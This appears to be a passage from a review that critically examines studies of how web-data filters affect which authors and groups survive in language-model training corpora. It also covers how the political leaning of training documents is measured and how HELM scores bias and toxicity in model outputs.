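*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) uses website owners' descriptions of themselves on "about" pages, rather than guessing who they are from their dialect. The researchers collected 10.3 million such pages from Common Crawl and extracted each site's topic, its country if mentioned, and whether it belonged to a person or an organisation. For individuals, they also extracted roles such as "teacher" or "mother". They then ran ten filters on another page from each site.

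For most of the filters, the study considered two cases: keeping only the best-scoring 10 percent of pages, and removing only the worst-scoring 10 percent. If a filter's scores were unrelated to the author's role, it would keep about 10 percent of each role's pages in the first case and remove about 10 percent in the second. The table lists some of the roles whose rates were furthest from 10 percent.

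| Filter | Roles kept most often | Roles removed most often |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages | Correspondents (38%), game developers (37%) | Home inspectors (33%), realtors (24%) |
| Similarity to Reddit-linked pages | Game developers (43%), game designers (39%) | Home inspectors (31%), realtors (26%) |
| Similarity to pages that Wikipedia cites | Correspondents (32%), mayors (30%) | Quilters (25%), home inspectors (24%) |
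| Similarity to Wikipedia, by classifier | Laureates (35%), sopranos (33%) | Wedding planners (21%), home inspectors (20%) |
| Similarity to Wikipedia, by perplexity | Law clerks (30%), litigators (26%) | Jewellery designers (17%), lighting designers (16%) |
| English detector fastText | Christians (32%), Catholics (31%) | Lighting designers (19%), production designers (18%) |
| English detector CLD3 | Counsellors (30%), celebrants (28%) | Lighting designers (24%), production designers (23%) |

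The quality filters acted largely as topic filters. Reddit users often link to pages about games and software, and a filter trained on those links kept the pages of people who make games and software. The classifier trained on Wikipedia removed 19 percent of pages by people who called themselves "mama", nearly twice the average rate. Lucy and colleagues did not measure gender, but this result suggests that a filter can remove women's writing because of its topic.

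Two more English detectors, CLD2 and langdetect, gave most pages nearly the same score. The tenth filter, a set of rules from Google DeepMind's Gopher model, removes pages that are very short or repetitive, or that lack common English words. It removed 42 percent of jewellery designers' pages but only 16 percent of counsellors', probably because a page of product photographs has little text.

Lucy and colleagues found that the filters tended to favour individuals' pages over organisations', although they had expected the opposite because organisations can pay for professional editing. Gopher's rules, for example, removed 28.3 percent of organisations' pages and 25.9 percent of individuals'. This is partly because many organisations' pages are shop listings, but nearly all the filters still scored individuals higher when the researchers compared pages on the same topic.

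English detectors often gave pages from Asia low scores. One detector, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Many Eastern Asian sites sell industrial equipment, a topic that scored low, but all four detectors still scored Asian pages lowest after the researchers controlled for topic and length. Some of these pages mix English with another language, and the detectors also misclassified foreign names as foreign text. The effect may be larger than measured, because the researchers had already excluded pages that fastText rated unlikely to be English.

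### Seven filters and the people named in web pages

Filters against harmful content remove much less text than quality filters, but they affect different people. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and related datasets and found that developers used eight approaches, including blocklists, toxicity classifiers, quality filters and bans on particular websites. Recent reports were usually vaguer than those from around 2021, and they found no mention of a filter against harmful content for ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* similarly notes that developers who report filtering for safety do not describe their methods or how much they remove.

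Stranisci and Hardmeier then tested seven filters on their Common Crawl samples, each of which contains about 128,000 mentions of people. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed. "Post-colonial" again refers to birthplace or ethnic group.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
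| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective API | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Most filters against harmful content lower women's share of mentions slightly, which only partly supports Stranisci and Hardmeier's conclusion that such filters systematically worsen women's underrepresentation. C4's blocklist removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate for men, but it removed so few mentions overall that women's share fell only from 21.5 to 21.2 percent. The OpenWebText filter had a much larger effect in the opposite direction, raising women's share to 24.7 percent, because it removed a third of the mentions of women but an even larger part of the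 mentions of men.

Whether the blocklist's effect is harmful depends on what the removed text was about. Among the Western women whose mentions the harm filters removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not among the five most common for Western women in the samples as a whole. A developer might want to remove many of those pages. Removals triggered by "married to", one of HateBase's five most frequent matches, are harder to defend because the phrase has no obvious connection with hate.

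Quality filters did not reduce the toxic share either. The OpenWebText filter kept 55 percent of all sentences but 69 percent of those the other filters had flagged as harmful. Flagged sentences were therefore about a quarter more common after filtering.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, compared four such filters with three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers while a chatbot is in use. If both kinds of system flag text about a group, that group could be disadvantaged both in training and in use. The researchers searched 102,727 Common Crawl documents for gender and nationality terms, and looked up the gender and birthplace of named people in Wikidata.

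C4's blocklist flagged 61.4 percent of sentences mentioning women and 47.3 percent of those mentioning men. It flagged 76.8 percent of sentences mentioning transgender people and 48.5 percent of those mentioning cisgender people (those who are not transgender). Llama Guard 3, a guardrail from Meta, flagged 38.1 percent for transgender people and 21.5 percent for cisgender people. The highest rates were for sentences mentioning Central Americans, of which the blocklist flagged 99.3 percent and Llama Guard 95.9 percent. Rates so close to 100 percent may come from many near-identical advertisements rather than varied writing about the region.

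The paper's conclusion that every system over-flags marginalised groups is too strong. HateBase flagged 3.5 percent of transgender mentions and 5.7 percent of cisgender ones, and the two filters that are classifiers flagged both at similar rates.

Stranisci and colleagues calculated the percentages only for the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they are not removal rates. Percentages calculated this way can differ between two groups even when a filter treats them identically. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blocklist flags 10 out of 1,000 sentences about each group, and other filters flag 10 more sentences about group A and 2 more about group B. The blocklist then accounts for 50 percent of the flagged sentences about A and 83 percent of those about B. The audit shows which systems flag which sentences in this set, but not how much text about each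 group the filters would remove from the whole crawl.

Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the sentences that the filters flagged and 91.3 percent of those that the guardrails flagged. These figures probably overstate how often the systems are wrong, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

### How one filter can lower both toxicity and representation

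In a hypothetical corpus of a million documents, 5 percent are in a minority dialect and the rest in the majority variety, and 2 percent of the documents in each are toxic. A filter catches 80 percent of the toxic documents in both, but it also wrongly removes 1 percent of the harmless documents in the majority variety and 10 percent of those in the minority dialect.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
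|---|---|---|
| Majority, harmless | 931,000 | 921,690 |
| Majority, toxic | 19,000 | 3,800 |
| Minority, harmless | 49,000 | 44,100 |
| Minority, toxic | 1,000 | 200 |
| Toxic share | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Minority share | 5.0% | 4.6% |

The filter cuts the toxic share by four fifths. But documents in the minority dialect make up 5 percent of the total and 34 percent of those wrongly removed, a disparity that a developer who looked only at the toxic share would miss.

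The minority share falls here only because the filter wrongly removes harmless documents at different rates in the two varieties. If it wrongly removed 1 percent in both, the toxic share would still fall to 0.4 percent and the minority share would stay at 5 percent. A filter can therefore reduce toxicity and keep representation fair if it is equally accurate for both groups. But if the minority's documents were toxic more often, even a perfect filter would lower its share.

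### The argument over filtering

The main argument for filtering is that a model trained on abuse will produce abuse. Mendu and colleagues add that unfiltered text can teach a model misinformation and social bias. Filtering may also protect against misuse. Anthropic removed documents above a harmfulness threshold from a model's training data and found no significant loss on tests of general knowledge, code and prose. EleutherAI argues that a model without dangerous knowledge is unlikely to help with an attack even if someone disables its refusals. But this research concerned harmful capabilities rather than insults. An average score on general tests could also hide a loss that affects only one dialect.

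Lucy and colleagues point out that some people would prefer developers not to use their work at all, so filtering does not necessarily harm the authors it excludes, either.

Critics respond that filters remove text from minorities along with abuse. Dodge and colleagues expect models to work badly for these minorities, and they recommend against using blocklists on web data. Supporters of filtering can reply that this is a case for better filters. For example, separating toxic from topical pages, as Mendu and colleagues do, could keep much of the medical, legal and political text that C4 lost.

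Better tools would still require judgement. In the 2026 audit, annotators marked some advertisements for sex work for removal because the ads objectified women, and marked others to be kept because removing them would make sex workers invisible. Stranisci and Hardmeier suggest using filters to guide human reviewers instead of deleting text automatically. That could work for a small, carefully chosen collection but hardly for billions of pages. Gururangan and colleagues accept that some selection is inevitable and ask developers to document their criteria and seek out text from underrepresented groups. In the invented example, adding about 4,400 harmless documents in the minority dialect would restore its 5 percent share.

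Blocklists that delete a whole document for one word remove a lot of harmless text, and better tools exist, so the case against them is strong, and much stronger than the case against filtering in general.

Only a training experiment can show whether either side is right about the resulting model; comparing a corpus before and after filtering cannot. The C4 blocklist removed about 185,000 of the roughly 440,000 documents that the classifier had labelled African American English, leaving about 255,000. A model trained without the removed documents may or may not handle the dialect noticeably worse.

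## The political leaning of training documents

Ceron and colleagues found that about 5 percent of the documents in a large English pretraining corpus lean left or right, and that left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones by roughly two to one. The first version of their study covered only the data behind the Allen Institute's Olmo 2. The latest covers the data behind Olmo 3, Falcon 2 (pretrained on RefinedWeb) and Pythia (pretrained on The Pile). The direction of the skew has stayed the same, but its size depends a good deal on the classifier. The documents' political leaning correlates strongly with the models' political answers, but this correlation is harder to interpret than its strength suggests.

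### Sampling and labelling the documents

Ceron and colleagues drew random samples with a method that reads through a corpus once and gives every document the same chance of selection. They left out code, mathematics and text in other languages, so their percentages apply only to the English prose in each corpus. To check the sample size, they drew one sample of 100,000 documents and then another of 200,000 from the version of Dolma used for Olmo 2. Left-leaning documents made up 4.1 percent of the first sample and 4.3 percent of the second, while right-leaning documents made up 1.5 and 1.6 percent.

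Two open language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, labelled each document left, neutral or right. If one model labelled a document left or right and the other labelled it neutral, the document counted as political. If one labelled it left and the other right, the document received Gemma's label.

Both models had instructions to consider a document's vocabulary, its positions, and what it covers or omits. The instructions defined left as a clear bias towards "Democratic/progressive viewpoints" and right as a clear bias towards Republican or conservative ones. They also listed typical vocabulary for each side, such as "death tax" for the right and "estate tax" for the left. "Estate tax" is a poor example, because it is the ordinary legal name of the tax in the United States, and any guide to writing a will might use it.

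The researchers tested the classifier on 2,923 news articles. They started with 4,434 articles from 94 of the most visited American news sites of 2019 and dropped neutral articles until there were as many neutral as left-leaning ones. Two people with postgraduate degrees in relevant subjects had rated each article from 1 (very left) to 7 (very right), and a third had settled their disagreements. Qwen and Gemma each reached an F1 of about 0.7, compared with 0.59 for the best of the smaller classifiers the researchers trained for the task.

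### The left and right shares

In the latest version, the pretraining corpora contain between 1.66 and 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. The ratio for Dolma 3, the main Olmo 3 corpus, is 1.77. A smaller share of the post-training documents is political (about 2.5 percent, against 5.4 percent in pretraining), but the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is higher. It is about 6.3 in Olmo 3's example dialogues and 4.5 in its preference data, which pairs better answers with worse ones.

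An earlier round of the study used a different labeller, Llama 3.1 70B, and Olmo 2's training data. Dolmino, in the second row, is a smaller and more selective collection used near the end of Olmo models' pretraining.

| Data | Documents sampled | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma (Olmo 2 version) | 299,915 | 4.3% | 1.5% | 2.75 |
| Dolmino (Olmo 2 version) | 200,000 | 5.3% | 1.7% | 3.12 |
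| RefinedWeb | 200,000 | 3.0% | 1.3% | 2.28 |
| The Pile | 200,000 | 3.9% | 1.5% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 2 example dialogues | 193,447 | 1.5% | 0.13% | 11.8 |
| Olmo 2 preference data | 313,609 | 1.8% | 0.29% | 6.3 |

The skew in the post-training data may come partly from answers in which an assistant declines to repeat a stereotype. When the researchers grouped the political documents by topic, one of the common topics in the example dialogues had "request", "harmful", "stereotypes" and "respectful" among its most typical words, which seem to come from such answers. The labelling instructions list social justice as a progressive cause, so a classifier could easily label these answers as left-leaning even if they mention no policy.

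All these ratios count documents, but a model learns from every word. If right-leaning documents were twice as long on average, a left-to-right ratio of 1.77 would fall below 1 when measured in words.

### How labelling errors change the ratio

Both labellers miss left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones. On the news test, Gemma found 50 percent of the left-leaning articles and 68 percent of the right-leaning ones, and Qwen found 51 and 73 percent. A correction similar to the one for toxicity rates is possible:

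true number ≈ number labelled × precision / recall

Precision is the share of a label's uses that are correct, and recall is the share of documents on that political side that the classifier labels correctly. Correcting for the combined classifier's precision and recall on news raises Dolma 3's ratio from 1.77 to about 2.3. Using Gemma's precision and recall alone would raise it to 2.4, and using Qwen's alone would raise it to 2.7. Llama's errors ran slightly the other way, so the same correction lowers the earlier Dolma ratio from 2.75 to about 2.5. Much of the apparent fall between the two rounds may therefore be due to the change of labeller.

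The correction wrongly assumes that the classifier makes the same errors on web pages as on news. Qwen wrongly labeled 10 percent of the neutral news articles as political. If it made this error as often on ordinary web pages, about a tenth of each corpus would count as political, but the actual figure is about half that. Neutral news is often about politics, while the largest topics among the neutral documents in the corpora and post-training data included casual conversation, Python programming, arithmetic and cancer research, which few readers would mistake for partisan writing.

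Even a low rate of false alarms could distort the ratio, because neutral documents are so numerous. Suppose the classifier labels 35,000 documents in a million left and 20,000 right, a ratio of 1.75. If it wrongly labels 1 percent of neutral documents left and 0.2 percent right, the ratio among the correctly labelled documents is 1.4. If those error rates are swapped, the ratio is more than 3. Ceron and colleagues also tested the classifier on hand-labelled documents from Dolma, but they included only documents with a clear left or right position, so the test could not measure false alarms on neutral documents.

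Language models may misjudge a text's political leaning because of its subject or a party name attached to it. *Media Bias Detector* (2025), which describes a tool for analysing American news, reports that its language model tied climate change and women's healthcare to the Democrats, and immigration and crime to the Republicans, whatever the article argued. A model that labelled training documents this way would count a plain explanation of the greenhouse effect as left-leaning, so the measured leaning of the training data would partly reflect which subjects people write about. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, repeated an experiment in which people had judged political statements with a party's name attached. Only the names of extreme parties had biased the human judges, but the names of centre-left and centre-right parties also biased the language models.

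Accuracy also varies a lot between tests. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to label 12,000 news articles, divided equally among the three categories in the title. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with the reference labels on 48 percent of the articles, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Most of the models chose "center" too often. A labeller that made this mistake equally often with left and right documents would undercount both but leave the ratio between them unchanged. The news tests by Ceron and colleagues suggest that the mistake is more common with left-leaning documents.

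### Checking the skew by news outlet

Ceron and colleagues also give a second estimate, which they describe as classifier-free. They used the human ratings to sort the 94 news outlets, counting an outlet as left-leaning if more of its articles were rated left than right. They then searched the corpora for the outlets' web addresses. Left-leaning outlets accounted for 1.09 percent of the documents in Dolma 3 and right-leaning outlets for 0.20 percent. In RefinedWeb, the figures were 1.34 and 0.22 percent. In each of the three corpora with web addresses, 80 to 86 percent of the matched documents came from left-leaning outlets.

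This is useful evidence that the language models did not create the skew, but it reveals little about the skew's size. Most of the imbalance is already in the list, which has 74 left-leaning outlets and only 20 right-leaning ones. If every outlet supplied the same number of documents, 79 percent would come from the left-leaning ones. The check also counts every article from a left-leaning outlet as left-leaning, including football reports, even if nearly all the outlet's articles are neutral. And the paper is inconsistent about which documents it counted. One sentence says the shares cover all documents, but another restricts the check to documents that the classifier had labelled left or right, which would mean that the check was not independent of the classifier.

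A list of large news sites also misses much of the right-leaning writing, which comes from blogs more often than left-leaning writing does. The earlier round covered the 25 most common websites among Dolma's political documents. Blogs among these sites supplied 17 percent of the right-leaning documents and 12 percent of the left-leaning ones, while well-known news outlets supplied 7 percent and 11 percent. *The Guardian* and *HuffPost* were the largest left-leaning sources. Some right-leaning text came from *National Review* and *The Telegraph*, but more came from online communities and newer sites such as FreeRepublic and Townhall.

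The gap was wider in the more selective Dolmino, where news outlets supplied 14 percent of the left-leaning documents and 1 percent of the right-leaning ones. Most of the other right-leaning documents came from blogs, and some came from Conservapedia and the Institute for Creation Research, two fundamentalist Christian sites. A model trained on Dolmino would learn left-leaning arguments partly from professional journalism and right-leaning arguments largely from amateur writing, a difference that the ratio of 3.12 does not measure.

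### From leaning to stance

To compare documents with models, Ceron and colleagues moved from general leaning to eight specific policies. A language model read the political documents and judged whether each one supported a policy, opposed it or did neither. The stance score is

stance score = (support − oppose) / (support + oppose)

The score is 1 if every document with a position supports the policy, −1 if every one opposes it, and 0 if equal numbers support and oppose it. The table gives the counts for the Olmo 2 version of Dolma and the scores for four datasets, calculated from the published counts. Ceron and colleagues treat support for the first four policies as left-wing and support for the last four as right-wing.

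| Policy | Support in Dolma | Oppose in Dolma | Dolma score | RefinedWeb score | The Pile score | Example dialogues score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More environmental protection | 1,513 | 376 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Liberal society (civil and minority rights) | 4,219 | 1,137 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 |
| Larger welfare state | 1,427 | 438 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| Open foreign policy | 859 | 534 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
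| Law and order | 1,310 | 1,774 | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.39 |
| Restrictive migration policy | 413 | 588 | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.67 |
| Liberal economic policy (free markets) | 681 | 2,134 | −0.52 | −0.49 | −0.47 | −0.42 |
| Restrictive financial policy (spending cuts) | 363 | 1,289 | −0.56 | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.53 |

All four datasets lean left on all eight policies, but by very different margins. If left- and right-leaning documents covered every policy equally often and always matched their own side's position, a ratio of 2.75 would produce a score of 0.47 or −0.47 on each policy. The scores for migration and policing are much closer to zero. The scores for the example dialogues are more extreme but are based on little text, since only 104 of those documents contain a position on migration.

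The stance labels are better validated than the leaning labels because the researchers tested them on documents from Dolma itself. Two people, one of them an author of the paper, labelled 200 documents for each policy. Qwen3.6-27B reached an average precision of 0.77 and recall of 0.88. But some categories were very small. For one policy, only 8 of the 200 documents opposed it, so one mistake would change the recall for that category by 12.5 percentage points.

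### What a correlation of 0.88 can show

The researchers questioned the models about the same eight policies and correlated the models' stance scores with those of their training data.

| Model | Training data | Correlation | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3 after example dialogues | Example dialogues | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
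| Olmo 3 after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (final version) | Preference data | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88. Each correlation is calculated from eight points, one per policy, and the intervals are wide, although the paper calls all but Pythia's "tight". Five of the seven rows concern one family of models, so they aren't separate tests. Pythia's result is not statistically significant, which the researchers attribute to its many invalid answers.

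A more basic problem is how the policies are coded. Four have positive scores when a text leans left and four have negative ones, so any two left-leaning sources will correlate strongly. If a corpus and a model both leaned left on every policy, with strengths spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, the expected correlation would be about 0.82 even if the strengths in one were unrelated to those in the other. A correlation of 0.88 is good evidence that model and corpus lean the same way on most policies, but weak evidence that the model leans furthest where the corpus does. The researchers' one observation in favour of this stronger claim is that law and order has the weakest stance in both the documents and the models' answers.

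The correlation also does not show which corpus is responsible. The four pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, and RefinedWeb and The Pile at 0.997. If a model correlates at 0.88 with one corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with another, then the model's correlation with the second must be between 0.71 and 0.98, even if the model was not trained on it. When the policies are recoded so that a positive score always means left, Dolma and The Pile still correlate at 0.97, by the counts in the stance table. The corpora resemble each other in the strength of their stances as well as the direction, probably because most of them draw heavily on the same web.

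Studies of other biases have used designs that avoid some of these problems. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) examined stereotypes in models at successive stages of training. At each stage, it compared a model's bias with how often stereotyped words occurred together in the model's pretraining corpus, allowing for word frequency and sentence length. The association between the two grew early in pretraining, while the models were also getting better at predicting text, and post-training largely preserved it. This is still only a correlation, but because it develops during training, it is harder to dismiss as a coincidence than one measured only after training has finished.

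### Supreme Court cases and C4

Two other studies measured political content in training data by searching for particular subjects. Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025), in *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, used 32 US Supreme Court cases on issues such as abortion, gun control and voting rights. For each case, they searched five corpora for keywords and the names of the parties. The Dolma search retrieved between 57 and 2,005 documents per case. Llama 3 70B then rated each document's support for the court's decision from 1 to 5. The researchers also asked eight language models for their view of each case, 30 times per model, and had survey answers from at least 1,500 Americans per case.

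Two post-trained versions of the first Olmo model correlated with Dolma, their pretraining corpus, at 0.57 and 0.63. These correlations are lower than those of Ceron and colleagues, but they are based on 32 cases instead of eight policies, so they are more informative. GPT-4o and both Olmo models matched Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR (another web corpus) significantly better than they matched the public, Democrats or Republicans. If the models had merely leaned left, they should have matched Democrats well too.

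Xu and colleagues also found that Llama 3 70B correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, an approximation of its training data, and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents. Both figures come from the same 32 cases and so are not independent. The researchers therefore compared them using the Williams test, which accounts for how strongly RedPajama and the Democratic respondents correlate with each other. The difference was not significant, so it is unclear whether the model resembles the corpus or the Democrats more.

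The same difficulty in identifying a corpus arises with GPT-4o, whose answers correlated significantly with three public corpora although OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. Llama's labelling could also have made the corpora seem to agree with the models more than they do, if its own leanings affected its ratings of the documents and other language models have similar leanings. Its ratings correlated at 0.68 with a human annotator's, so such an effect is possible. Unlike Ceron and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation with post-training data, but they found documents for only 15 of the 32 cases in one post-training dataset and 10 in the other.

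*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 topics in C4. Language models labelled the documents while role-playing people with different political views, and the researchers combined the results. They found strong left-leaning majorities on social topics such as gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but a fairly even balance on economics. *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a summary of the paper by the consultancy OwnYourAI, reports that 73 percent of the topics leaned left. It also gives correlations with C4 for two small models: 0.56 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 4B, though the Gemma correlation was not significant.

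The same summary describes an editorial on tax reform whose label depended on which reader the model was playing. On a scale where positive numbers mean right, the model rated the editorial's political orientation −0.2 when playing a left-wing opponent of tax increases and 0.6 when playing a right-wing opponent.

The results for economics conflict with those of Ceron and colleagues, who found about three opponents of free-market policies for every supporter in their corpora. The corpora differ, but how the documents were chosen may matter more. Ceron and colleagues looked for stances only in documents already labelled left or right. A business page that takes competition and private ownership for granted would probably be labelled neutral and excluded, leaving mostly arguments about capitalism. A study that selects documents by topic would be more likely to include such a page. If so, the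 stance scores overstate opposition to markets on the web.

### Left and right outside the United States

The classifier defines left and right in American terms. Its instructions name the Democratic and Republican parties, and Ceron and colleagues tested it on American news. But the corpora include British newspapers and political writing from many other countries. One topic in the political documents concerns Narendra Modi and India's governing party, the BJP, and another concerns Israel and the Palestinians. The classifier can place such texts only by their likeness to one American party or the other. Articles from a state newspaper that praises its government may not fit anywhere on the scale.

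Stances on policies are easier to compare across countries than left-right labels, because support for emission limits means much the same in Delhi as in Ohio. Ceron and colleagues chose broad policy areas partly to make such comparisons easier. But they also assign each policy to the left or right, which makes comparison harder again. They count support for public healthcare as left-wing, although many European conservatives also support it. They place open foreign policy, which they define to include international trade, on the left, but they place the policy that includes free markets on the right. An essay in favour of a free-trade agreement could therefore count for both sides.

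The studies of Olmo, Falcon and Pythia are also limited to English documents and English questions. Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation between BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, and the corpora they compared it with, and suggest that text in other languages may have shaped its answers. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (Lim and Röttger, 2026), which tests models on American and Chinese issues in two languages, notes that there is little evidence on how political bias varies between languages.

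### Whether an uneven count is a fault

Ceron and colleagues ask developers to document the political make-up of their training data, so that others can trace a model's behaviour to it. They do not ask for equal representation of political views, and they consider full neutrality impossible, since giving every opinion equal space could mean including defences of Nazism.

The Manhattan Institute, an American free-market think tank that criticizes left-leaning chatbots, argues that a consistent political lean across most AI systems could make opinion more uniform, or divide society into people who trust AI and people who don't. It wants systems to give accurate information and stay neutral on questions of value. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets a similar goal of having the company's models treat opposing views with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis.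 Both standards apply to a model's answers, and neither requires equal numbers of left- and right-leaning documents in the training data.

Judging a model's answers for political bias makes more sense than balancing the number of left- and right-leaning documents in its training data. To balance Dolma 3 by deletion, a developer would have to remove more than two fifths of the documents labelled left. This would leave in the many left-leaning documents that the classifier misses and remove some harmless pages about climate or healthcare. Right-leaning text is also not scarce in absolute terms, since 1.5 percent of a corpus of 2.5 billion documents is nearly 40 million. The quality of that text is a better reason for concern than its quantity. A developer who wants a model to explain conservative arguments well might gain more from adding good conservative journalism and scholarship than from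 deleting articles from *The Guardian*.

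## Liang et al. (2022): measuring bias and toxicity in what models write

In 2022, Liang and colleagues at Stanford University gave 30 language models from 12 organisations the same tasks and examined what they wrote. Their benchmark, HELM, is named after the paper, *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*. The researchers did not audit the models' training data and had no access to it for most of the models, though the corpora behind BLOOM, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX were among the exceptions. HELM can therefore detect skew in a model's answers but cannot trace its source. Newer models have long replaced all 30, but other researchers still use HELM's measures.

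### Ordinary tasks and seven measures

Each scenario in HELM is a task, such as summarising news articles or answering questions about a story, with a set of test cases. A model typically saw five worked examples and then had to complete a new case. For each of 16 core scenarios, Liang and colleagues tried to measure accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness to typing errors, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. They managed 98 of the 112 combinations of scenario and measure. Another 26 scenarios test particular abilities and harms.

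Earlier researchers had mostly measured toxicity with prompts designed for the purpose, as Gehman and colleagues did. Liang and colleagues also wanted to know how much bias and toxicity appear when people use a model for everyday work.

HELM distinguishes fairness from bias. Fairness concerns accuracy, for example whether a model answers a question equally well when the question contains words from African American English. Bias concerns the text a model produces, whether or not its answers are correct. A model could answer questions about men and women equally well and still mention men twice as often when it writes freely.

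### Bias as distance from equal shares

For demographic representation, Liang and colleagues counted the words in a model's output that belong to each group's word list. They turned the counts into shares and measured how far these were from a reference distribution:

representation bias = ½ Σ | p(i) − r(i) |

Here p(i) is group i's share of the counted words and r(i) is its share in the reference. HELM uses equal shares as the reference. The score is 0 when the two sets of shares match. If all the counted words belong to one group, the score is 0.5 when two groups are compared and 0.667 when three are.

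The paper illustrates this with four short sentences that contain two female terms ("her" and "daughter") and five male ones. The female share is 2/7, or 0.286, and the male share is 0.714. Each differs from 0.5 by 0.214, so the score is 0.214.

Stereotypical association uses the same formula but counts only outputs that contain a particular word, such as an occupation. Three of the four sentences mention a mathematician, and together they contain one female term and three male terms. The female and male shares are 0.25 and 0.75, so the score for "mathematician" is 0.25. A model's overall score is the average over a long list of such words.

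The choice of reference has a large effect on the score. Suppose the four sentences were a summary of news articles in which 40 percent of the gendered words were female. The score falls from 0.214 to 0.114 if the reference changes from equal shares to 40 percent female and 60 percent male. The articles would score 0.1 against equal shares, so almost half of the 0.214 came from the articles. Liang and colleagues suggest that future measures of bias in summaries should account for bias in the source documents.

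The score also does not show which group a model favours, since five female terms and two male ones would give 0.214 as well. It counts words rather than people, so the mathematician referred to as both "his" and "he" in one example sentence is counted twice. Counting each person once gives two women and four men, which lowers the score to 0.167.

Small samples make the association scores unreliable. If a model's output contains only four gendered words in texts that mention a welder, an unbiased model would still score 0.19 on average, because four coin tosses usually don't split evenly. With a hundred such words, the average would be 0.04. The list of occupations also includes gendered words such as "nun", "dad", "actress" and "congressman", so a model can score as biased for correctly associating nuns with female words.

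For race, the researchers counted surnames from three lists: Asian, Hispanic and White. There is no list for Black people. "Williams" and "Jackson", both common surnames among Black Americans, are on the White list, so an article about Serena Williams would count towards White representation.

### Little toxicity in everyday tasks

Liang and colleagues measured toxicity as the share of outputs that Perspective API scored at 0.5 or higher. In the core scenarios, this share was close to zero for nearly all models. In one set of news summaries, the highest rate was 0.6 percent, from Microsoft and Nvidia's 530-billion-parameter model. Only questions about stories led to noticeably more toxic outputs. These results are reassuring for people who use models to summarise news, though such tasks are unlikely to prompt abusive text.

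The paper's illustration of the measure appears to include a false positive. The prompt begins a sentence about the father of Caspar Weinberger, an American politician, and the completion marked as toxic is "son of an immigrant grocer". When true rates are well below 1 percent, a few such mistakes could determine which model appears most toxic.

The researchers also describe bias as low and similar across models. The chart behind this claim shows only gender representation, and the results for race look different. In summaries of articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, YaLM, from the Russian company Yandex, had the highest racial representation score, 0.651, and GPT-J had the second highest, 0.399. Neither score is low, since with three groups 0.399 means that one group supplied 73 percent of the counted surnames, and 0.651 means 98 percent. But the articles themselves may have been nearly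 as lopsided, and YaLM, trained on a great deal of Russian text, was one of the least accurate models in English.

Models summarising the same articles would also be likely to get similar scores, because a summary of a report on a male senator will say "he" whichever model writes it. Rankings changed from task to task as well. YaLM had the most gender bias of any model on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and some of the least on another set of news summaries.

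Models with less gender bias were not always less toxic. T0++, a descendant of Google's T5, was the most toxic model in head-to-head comparisons but among the three with the least gender bias. GPT-3, listed as "davinci", was among the four most gender-biased models but one of the less toxic. Models with higher fairness scores also tended to have more gender bias, with an average correlation above 0.5, possibly because fairness scores in HELM rose and fell with accuracy, and an accurate summary of an article about men mentions mostly men.

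### More toxicity after toxic prompts

The models behaved differently when given prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. After toxic prompts, eight models, including GPT-3, produced toxic text in at least 10 percent of outputs, and YaLM in 15.7 percent. After non-toxic prompts, YaLM's rate was 2.8 percent, and GPT-3 had the highest rate, at 3.4 percent. These rates are much lower than those of Gehman and colleagues mainly because HELM reports the share of all outputs that are toxic, while the earlier study reported the chance of at least one toxic output in 25.

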